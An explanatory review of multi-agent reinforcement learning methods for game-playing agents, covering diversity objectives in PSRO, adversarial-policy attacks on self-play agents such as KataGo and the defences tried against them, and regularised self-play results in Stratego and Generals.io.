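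Diversity looks more useful in the Overcooked experiments. Lauffer and colleagues paired agents from many training runs, and RPG's diverse agents worked almost perfectly with any partner in two simple kitchens. They did less well in two more complicated kitchens, but rarely scored close to zero with one another. Self-play agents often failed with unfamiliar partners. The experiments only tested partners from a handful of training methods.

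RPG is slow to train. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators roughly triples that time. RPG also needs large batches of games because estimates of a manipulator's influence are noisy. There is no proof that the agents converge to policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Paying for diversity only above a threshold

A simpler remedy is to pay no diversity bonus until an agent is good enough at the task. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, developed this for single agents such as simulated robots, which may later meet an obstacle or lose the use of a motor. They train one network to behave in several different ways and reward it when an observer could tell which behaviour it is using. The reward is

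$$r+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R\ge R^*-\varepsilon\big]\,\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\tilde r$ the diversity bonus and $\alpha$ its weight. $R$ is the policy's total task reward and $R^*$ the best achievable total. The bracketed condition switches the bonus on only when $R$ is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

With a margin of 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. Policy B from the start of this section scores only 0.2, so it gets no bonus and can't beat policy A, however heavily the bonus is weighted. As long as the bonus is never negative, the best policy under this objective loses at most $\varepsilon$ in task reward.

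The designer has to know the best score, $R^*$, which Kumar and colleagues estimate by training an ordinary agent first. A robot task needs only one such training run, but in PSRO $R^*$ changes whenever the opponents' meta-strategy does, so every iteration would need another.

A threshold also excludes strategies that look poor now but will be valuable later. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, the largest number earns one point less than the best reply until the last step. If the threshold only allowed strategies less than one point below the best reply, the bonus could never lead to the largest number, which ends the search.

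### Choosing between the remedies

No single remedy deals with all the failures. The table compares how well each would prevent three of them.

| Remedy | Losing on purpose in a competitive game | Choosing the dominated action D | Sabotage after a failed handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small λ | Works if λ is low enough | Works below 0.1 | Works only if λ is tiny |
| λ that fades to zero | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | May leave the habit |
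| Task-score threshold | Works | Works only with a margin below 0.1 | Doesn't work |
| Penalty for leaving human-like play | Discourages it | No human data for this game | Discourages it |
| Rationality constraint | Works if the policy loses to everyone | Works | Not guaranteed |

A small λ is the easiest to try, but it limits the search to strategies that sacrifice little task reward. Fading λ out during training allows a wider search at first and should work well in competitive games, where continued training on task reward penalises bad habits. Handshakes are harder to remove this way. A team that trains only with itself always completes the handshake, so it never reaches the point where it would sabotage the task, and training doesn't correct that behaviour.

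The threshold fails to rule out handshakes for a similar reason. It applies to a team's score when it plays by itself, and the plain agents in Hanabi scored almost as well on that measure as ADVERSITY's. A designer would have to set a threshold for play with other partners too, but adversarial diversity is designed to produce low scores with those partners.

AlphaStar's training included a penalty for departing from human-like play. People who want to win rarely resign on purpose, so an agent with a policy close to theirs is unlikely to do so either. However, this approach requires a large set of human games, and the penalty discourages strategies that humans haven't discovered, which are among those a diverse population should find.

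The rationality constraint needs no human data and doesn't limit how far agents can depart from existing play. It excludes only policies that aren't a best response to any partner or opponent. This is a weak constraint in competitive games. For example, in the version of rock-paper-scissors with X, it would still allow scissors, which loses to X but is the best response to paper.

The last option is to accept odd behaviour but use the odd agents only in training, so that the behaviour stays out of the deployed agent. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) train a single agent against a varied population of opponents to make it more robust. The risk is small in competitive games. An opponent that loses on purpose wastes a training run, but prioritised sampling will soon stop choosing it.

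In cooperative games, the result depends on how the deployed agent learns from the other agents. Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent to cook well and also imitate eight Overcooked teams, using only games each team had played with itself. Because agents sabotage strangers but not their own copies, these games contained little sabotage to imitate. They then paired the trained agent with each of 25 people in a kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way.

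| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play agent | 2.08 |
| Agent trained on teams without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained on teams with mixed-play | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

Even the teams without mixed-play produced a slightly better partner than self-play, although some users found that partner confused at times. The much higher score with mixed-play suggests that handshakes and similar habits still hurt performance when the final agent only imitates them.

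Training directly with saboteurs is far worse, because nothing the learner does can improve the result. When Lauffer and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training in STORM, the adversary did not collect coins, and the learner ended with zero reward.

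## Testing populations with newly trained attackers

Training with unusual opponents is worthwhile only if it makes the deployed agent harder to beat. The most direct test is to train a new opponent solely to beat that agent.

### How the test works

The tester freezes the finished agent (the victim) and trains a new agent (the attacker) against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. PSRO similarly trains each new policy against frozen opponents. The tester records how often the attacker wins and how much training it needed.

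Suppose the game is symmetric, a win counts +1, a loss counts −1 and there are no draws. An attacker that wins a share $w$ of its games then earns $2w-1$ on average. A best response would earn at least as much, so when both players use the victim's policy,

$$\text{expl}(\pi_{\text{victim}},\pi_{\text{victim}})\ \ge\ 2w-1$$

If an attacker wins 97% of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1. An attacker that wins only 30% gives a lower bound of −0.4. Exploitability is never negative, so this bound adds no information, and the failed attack doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

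The computation used to train an attacker is also only a bound, but an upper one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of computation that can produce an attacker with a given win rate. A successful attack shows that this amount is no higher than what was used to train the attacker, but a better method might need much less.

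An agent that survives one kind of attack could still fail under another, because different methods may find different weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses a quality-diversity search instead of a trained attacker to find game situations that the victim handles badly.

To compare two victims fairly, a tester should give their attackers the same training budget and repeat each attack several times. The best attacker matters more than the average one, because a real opponent can discard failed attempts.

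### Attackers that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this kind of attack on agents trained by self-play. Their victims were simulated robots that another research team had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe the victim's body but had no access to its neural network.

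In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker from the original training won 47% of its games. The newly trained attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. It never stood up. It collapsed on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the games with a runner that couldn't see the blocker's position. The table shows the blocker's win rate.

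| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by confusing the runner with the sight of its body, and had not learned to block well.

In this game and in sumo wrestling, opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time. This suggests that adding strange but aimless opponents to a population would have done little to prevent the attack, and that the useful opponents are those that have learned to win in a strange way.

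The attack's success varied by victim and environment. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take fewer numbers to describe. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more ways to confuse a victim when it controls more of what the victim observes.

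Gleave and colleagues also tried to harden the runner by training it further against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate from 86% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced the forgetting, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. They then trained new attackers against the hardened runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

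The original victims had trained against many old versions of their opponents, chosen at random as in fictitious play. All of these opponents came from the same self-play process, and none had trained to exploit a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues suggested instead a population in which designers keep adding new agents and train each one for a long time against a fixed opponent.

### Does a larger population help?

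Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version of this idea. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents. Training alternated between teaching the opponents to beat a frozen protagonist and teaching the protagonist to beat all the frozen opponents. They kept everything else as close as possible to ordinary self-play so that any difference in the results would come from the population.

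They used two small zero-sum games. One was Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag, changed so that a player who gets hit loses a point. In the other, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor doesn't. The aggressor scores by staying close to the target and keeping the defender away from it.

For each training method, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims with different random seeds and attacked each three times. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million. The main measure was how many steps an attacker needed to start outperforming its victim.

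In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform agents trained by self-play, though some of these agents were much harder to beat than others. Czempin and Gleave then trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more steps to beat agents trained with larger populations, although the results were noisy and the gains became smaller as the populations grew. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as against agents trained by self-play.

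This protection required $n+1$ times as much training as self-play, because each of the $n$ opponents trained for as many steps as the protagonist. The following table compares the amount of training used for attack and defence.

| Laser Tag victim | Total training steps | Steps before the attacker outperforms it | Attack as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 25 million | under 15 million | under 60% |
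| 80 opponents | 2,025 million | under 30 million | under 1.5% |

The defender used 81 times as many resources to make the attack require about twice as many. The comparison also matched the two kinds of victim by their own number of steps rather than by total computation, so it doesn't show that a population is the best use of the extra resources.

Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable. A defender may have much more computing power than its attackers, or may be able to limit how many games they play against the agent. More self-play after an agent has converged usually doesn't help, so a population at least gives the defender a way to use the computation. But the defender can't limit access if anyone can download the agent.

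After about 20 million steps, attackers began to do worse on average against the self-play victims, while attackers facing population-trained victims kept improving and eventually beat them. Comparing only the final attackers would therefore make self-play look more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacks on self-play agents are less stable, since the results of different attackers also spread further apart as training went on. Such instability offers little protection, because whoever trains an attacker can save its best version before its performance declines.

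Simple Push gave clearer results. In the original game, attackers could not outperform agents trained by self-play. The researchers therefore added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which don't affect the game and which an ideal player would ignore. Attacks then succeeded, particularly when the attacker played the defender, who knows the real target and can mislead the aggressor. After 25 million steps, such an attacker scored almost twice as much against the self-play aggressor as the ordinary defender did.

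Training aggressors against a population of opponents removed most of this weakness. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the aggressors to do better against them than the aggressors' training opponents did. Even after twice as many steps as the aggressors, the attack was fairly weak. Two opponents were enough for this protection, and Czempin and Gleave found no significant gain from using 4, 8 or 16.

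They offer two explanations. Simple Push may have only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows many variations. Or a little variety may be enough to teach an agent to ignore the signals. If the first is right, the population needs to grow with the number of distinct strategies, not the size of the game, so a small population could be enough for a complex game with few sensible plans. The experiment covers too few games to tell.

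The opponents in each population had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random seeds. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding opponents without deliberately making them different. Different seeds can produce near-copies, as in the Overcooked experiments, and here all the opponents were also looking for weaknesses in the same protagonist, so some of the 80 opponents in Laser Tag may have been redundant. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would suffice if training made them as different as possible, but did not test this.

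The test may also have favoured the agents trained against a population. The attackers used the same learning algorithm as the training opponents, so they were likely to find similar strategies. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that another kind of attack might still beat these agents.

These results are more encouraging than those of Ding's Street Fighter experiment, where new attackers beat the league-trained agent about as often as they beat the agent trained only against its current opponent. But neither experiment included a very strong agent. The simulated robots were also well below human performance, so it was reasonable to wonder whether stronger agents would still have such weaknesses.

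### The attack on KataGo

Go was a natural game in which to test this. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than human professionals. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chances of winning, then searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

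In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers with a modified version of KataGo's training method. The attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires more access to the opponent than Gleave and colleagues' robots had, but anyone can get that access by downloading KataGo.

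An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo first and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Later in training, they also let KataGo search further.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

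Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. If they had tested the patch with only the old attacker, it would have looked like a perfect defence. The new attacker used a completely different strategy, now known as the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

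The cyclic attacker also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

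The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is easy enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless for him.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs. These win rates are low, but a player this weak should not win at all. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat several programs. A program can evidently play very well on average and still have large weaknesses, even in a game where both sides always try to win.

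### Three defences and their results

KataGo's developers began to defend against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon became almost harmless. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

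Tseng and colleagues followed this up with attacks on later versions of KataGo and on two defences of their own. The table gives their main results and, in the first two rows, those of Wang and colleagues. The last column divides all the computation that went into the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, by the computation that went into the victim. (The first figure is 10% and not 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

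| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
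| Attack positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network design | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

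#### Training on attack positions

In the new "gift" attack, the attacker creates a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up the capture of one. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the exchange wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but 512 visits is already enough for superhuman play in ordinary games.

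In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues still beat the May 2024 network with another cyclic attack, which used a larger, more oblong ring. They started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for about 290 more days on a single graphics processor (GPU). KataGo had trained for about 15,600 GPU-days between the two networks. Most of that training was for general strength, but an attacker that already has a working method can adapt with relatively little computation.

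#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker and the victim in turns. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the updated victim. After nine rounds, the victim could beat all the attackers it had trained against, and with enough search it usually won more than 95% of games.

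The ninth attacker, trained against this final victim, still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. Using only 5% as much computation as the defence, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but just 4% at 4,096. The defence thus gave some protection when the victim could search longer. However, it weakened ordinary play, and the defended version lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

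The middle rounds show why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against their victims, but the ninth attacker beat those victims too, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim.

#### Changing the network

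KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Its developer had suggested that this design might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The new transformer program played at roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without extra training, and a further-trained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore probably not the only cause of the weakness. The result is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's training took more than four times that in total, although the extra training it needed for this victim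 took about 410 GPU-days.

### One attacker at a time

Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds resembled training against a population, in that the victim met nine attackers in turn, but the attackers varied little. Each one started from its predecessor, and all of them used a cyclic attack. They differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a human player, and capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker can capture the ring works as a defence against every version.

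Forgetting doesn't explain the failure either. The victim still trained on games against all the earlier attackers and continued to beat them. But it didn't learn a rule that would also work against the next variation, so keeping more copies of these nine attackers would probably have changed little.

In a varied population, several attackers would train at the same time, start from different places and ideally win in different ways. The victim would need a policy that worked against all of them. With enough variety, learning how rings work might become easier than learning a separate defence against each attack. The population might also discover something like the gift attack before deployment. This is plausible, but none of the Go experiments tested it. Tseng and colleagues list a lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps, and suggest PSRO as one possible way to find cyclic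 attacks automatically and train the victim to resist them.

Different starting points would not guarantee different attacks. Tseng and colleagues started the gift attacker from an early version of the cyclic attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings. The separate attacker they trained against the nine-round victim started from the same early version but still found a cyclic attack. A designer might therefore have to reward attackers for, say, winning without a ring, which would bring back the problem of choosing a good diversity term.

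The computation required would also be large. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. A single attacker trained from scratch or from the early version took about 1,400 to 2,200 GPU-days. Twenty would take 28,000 to 44,000 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. Those twenty would be only one generation of attackers, and the victim might learn to beat them without becoming safe against the next.

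The Go results therefore provide strong evidence against relying on self-play or on a series of similar attackers, but almost no direct evidence about varied populations. AlphaStar trained in a league with many kinds of opponent, and players reportedly still beat it with uncommon strategies, but it played a different game. Nobody has trained a league agent and a self-play agent in Go with equal resources and then attacked both.

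### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo has since changed, but most of the changes don't settle whether it is robust.

An October 2025 release of KataGo (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) added an experimental feature for people who use the program to analyse games. If the user explores a line of play until the program finds a move it had missed, it can retain that move when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature helps with a blind spot that someone has already found, but it is off by default and does not train the network.

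The May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, and KataGo's developers later released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the strongest of these networks makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That may include some positions with rings, but it doesn't show that the network can withstand an attacker trained to find its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the cyclic attack, so the design alone is no reason to expect safety. The new networks may do better, since that transformer was small and had little training. Neither the release notes nor the announcement includes results against newly trained attackers.

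In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this advantage put his estimated chance of winning the last game at 99% before the first move. He also had five hours for that game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

According to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two. In the deciding game, he avoided fights, built up secure territory and won by 11.5 points. The result was impressive because KataGo had usually beaten professionals with the same handicap. But Shin won that game by playing well from a large lead, whereas a cyclic attack lets a much weaker player win from an even or losing position.

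## Strong self-play without a population

Training against a population might have prevented some of KataGo's weaknesses, but it would have taken a lot of compute. Some researchers who work on games with hidden information have instead kept a single self-playing agent and changed how it updates its policy, so that it stops cycling through the same strategies.

### Damping the cycle

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, is the simplest of these methods to write down. At each decision, as Rudolph and colleagues present it, the agent's next policy is

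$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A)-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

- $\mathbb{E}\,q(A)$ is the average value of the actions the policy chooses. On its own, this term would put all the probability on the action that is best against the current opponent, which is what makes naive self-play cycle.
- $\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet. A larger $\alpha$ makes the pull stronger.
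- $\frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$ is a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. It limits the size of each update, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger steps.

If the magnet chooses every action equally often, its pull works like an entropy bonus, which is a reward for acting unpredictably.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the magnet is needed. Suppose both players share a policy that initially plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The magnet plays all three moves equally often, and $\eta$ is 1.

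| Updates | Exploitability without the magnet (α = 0) | With the magnet (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Without the magnet, the policy favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each cycle takes it further from the even mixture. After 15 updates, it plays rock 83% of the time. A smaller $\eta$ would slow this drift but not stop it. With the magnet, the policy still circles, but each cycle brings it closer to equilibrium.

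This example makes the method look better than it otherwise would, because the magnet is the equilibrium. In the game with X, the equilibrium is to play X every time. With $\alpha=0.5$, the policy settles at playing X only 43% of the time, and its exploitability is 0.23. With $\alpha=0.1$, it plays X 95% of the time, and its exploitability is 0.02.

Designers therefore start with a strong magnet and weaken it during training. The step size has to fall too, because a weak magnet can damp only small steps. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy spirals outwards again unless $\alpha$ is more than about a sixth of $\eta$. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes coordinating the two settings as the core innovation in how its agents learn.

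### Variety inside one policy

PSRO gets variety by keeping separate policies and picking one before each game. An entropy bonus instead keeps a single policy random at every decision, so the agent faces different play from game to game even when it plays only itself. Training doesn't require storing earlier policies, and the latest policy is the one to deploy.

Losing this randomness does lasting damage. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, their agent improved fast at first, but its entropy collapsed. The agent then learned little more and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced the regularisation too slowly, the agent stayed weak.

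However, randomness at each move is a poor way to discover a long, unusual plan. If a plan needs 20 particular moves and the policy makes each of them 10% of the time, self-play will complete the plan about once in $10^{20}$ games. The agent can still learn the plan if the early moves help on their own. An exploiter that trains for days against one frozen agent can learn to string such moves together without having to play well against anyone else. We therefore have good reason to expect entropy to protect an agent against opponents who predict its moves, but less reason to expect it to prepare the agent for something like the cyclic attack on KataGo.

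### The largest comparison

Magnetic mirror descent shares many of its ingredients with ordinary policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also raise the value of the policy's actions, encourage entropy and limit the size of updates. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that these general-purpose methods, properly tuned, would do at least as well as PSRO and other specialised methods.

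Earlier comparisons could not settle this. Most used either tiny games such as Leduc poker or matches between the trained agents, whose results are hard to interpret when the game has cycles. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in five much larger games:

- Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player
- "phantom" tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks
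- 3×3 "dark" Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces
- an "abrupt" version of each of the last two, in which a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn

Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Exact calculation removes the main doubt about attacks on agents like KataGo, which is that a better attacker might have won more.

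The researchers compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), R-NaD (a specialised regularised method) and ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to solve poker-like games that are small enough to write out.

For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then ran the best five combinations again with ten new seeds, so that the result would not depend on a lucky first run. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

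The three general-purpose methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in both tic-tac-toe games and in abrupt Hex, but in ordinary dark Hex several of its settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Matches between the finished agents gave a similar ranking.

The exception may help explain why PSRO struggled in the other games. In 3×3 dark Hex, the first player can force a win, so PSRO needs to find only one correct policy. The three games where it did badly have no dice, yet their values lie between a draw and a win, so at least one player has to randomise. PSRO's single random choice at the start of each game is poorly suited to that, as Lanctot and colleagues had already suspected in poker.

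Sokota, who also worked on this study, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously. Rudolph and colleagues add that researchers expected ordinary policy gradients to fail and may not have tuned them carefully. These methods also need more entropy in such games than is usual in single-agent tasks.

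### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games involve placing pieces on a 3×3 board. They tested only the original 2017 version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. None of the runs used a diversity term, Anytime PSRO's least exploitable mixture, or a league with exploiters.

Ordinary PSRO may well have been far from finished after 10 million steps in Rudolph and colleagues' games. At the rate Zhang, Yang and colleagues used for Leduc poker, a far smaller game, that many steps would be enough for only about a dozen best responses. In their Goofspiel experiments, PSRO was still improving after 77 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues' own preliminary experiments suggested that all seven algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

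The starting settings may also have helped the winners. The researchers mostly used each program's default values and varied them at random, but for the general-purpose methods they began with an entropy setting that had already worked well in such games. They published every run so that readers could judge the tuning.

Even with these limits, the study is the best evidence that a designer with a modest budget should try a well-tuned policy gradient before building a population. It is much weaker evidence about leagues. AlphaStar's main agents used a policy gradient and a good deal of self-play, so the question for leagues is whether past opponents and exploiters add anything to a good learner. Vinyals and colleagues found that they did in StarCraft, but their self-play baseline lacked the carefully scheduled regularisation that Sokota and colleagues later used.

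### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. A predictable player is easy to beat, so the game is a demanding test of whether self-play can produce a well-randomised strategy.

DeepMind's DeepNash reached a high level at Stratego in 2022 with R-NaD. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the online platform Gravon and ranked among its top three players. Sokota and colleagues point out that few strong players still used Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

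Sokota and colleagues' agent, Ataraxos, learned from scratch by playing its current self, with no league and no human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Entropy regularisation keeps the arrangements varied, and regularisation also pulls the second network towards random moves. During a match, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves and makes one more regularised update before choosing a move.

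| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

In 2025, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The match gave him a fair chance to find a weakness, and the result is far more convincing than ROA-Star's nearly even record against StarCraft professionals under similar conditions.

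Niemeijer had more time against the agent in Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game. He first played 50 games against its network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 games against the full agent. It arranged its pieces using the same policy, so his earlier experience should have helped, but he won only 14 games and lost 31. Because the full agent is stronger, these results do not show how much he had learned, only that it was not enough for him to win more games than he lost.

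One experiment suggests that an agent that plays only against itself can still overfit. Ataraxos's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, and a penalty keeps the search close to the network's original choice. With the penalty, search raised the agent's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without it, the rating fell to 1733, because the search found moves that worked against the network's quirks but not against other opponents.

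Ataraxos lost very few games to people, but 20 games is far fewer than a machine can play against a frozen agent. The article and its methods section report matches against humans and other programs but no test with a newly trained attacker.

### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) examines whether a strong agent needs a pool of opponents. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base, or "general". They see only the cells next to their own territory and move at the same time, and both features tend to produce cycles.

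The agent trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, always played against its current version, and received a reward only for winning or losing. Straka and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the previous policy because training was stable without it, although PPO itself limits updates. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

They then froze the agent and entered it on the public one-against-one ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. The table shows its results against humans. The last two rows cover the two strongest players and include 15 games played after the two months ended.

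| Opponents | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 100 or higher | 110 | 48 | 70% |
| Rated 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 80% |
| Rated 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84% |
| Rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |

An earlier agent, zero v3, used human games, extra rewards for gaining land and armies, and a population of three models. It reached only the ladder's top 25, and it lost 22 of 23 games to the new agent, winning the other because of a connection failure. The new agent's success shows that a population is not necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io. We can't conclude from the comparison that zero v3's population was useless, because the new agent also had a different network and training method.

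An ablation could have separated these effects by training the same network with and without past opponents. Straka and colleagues tested other parts of their method, including the reward and the choice of which moves to learn from, but they did not vary the opponents or train an exploiter against the finished agent.

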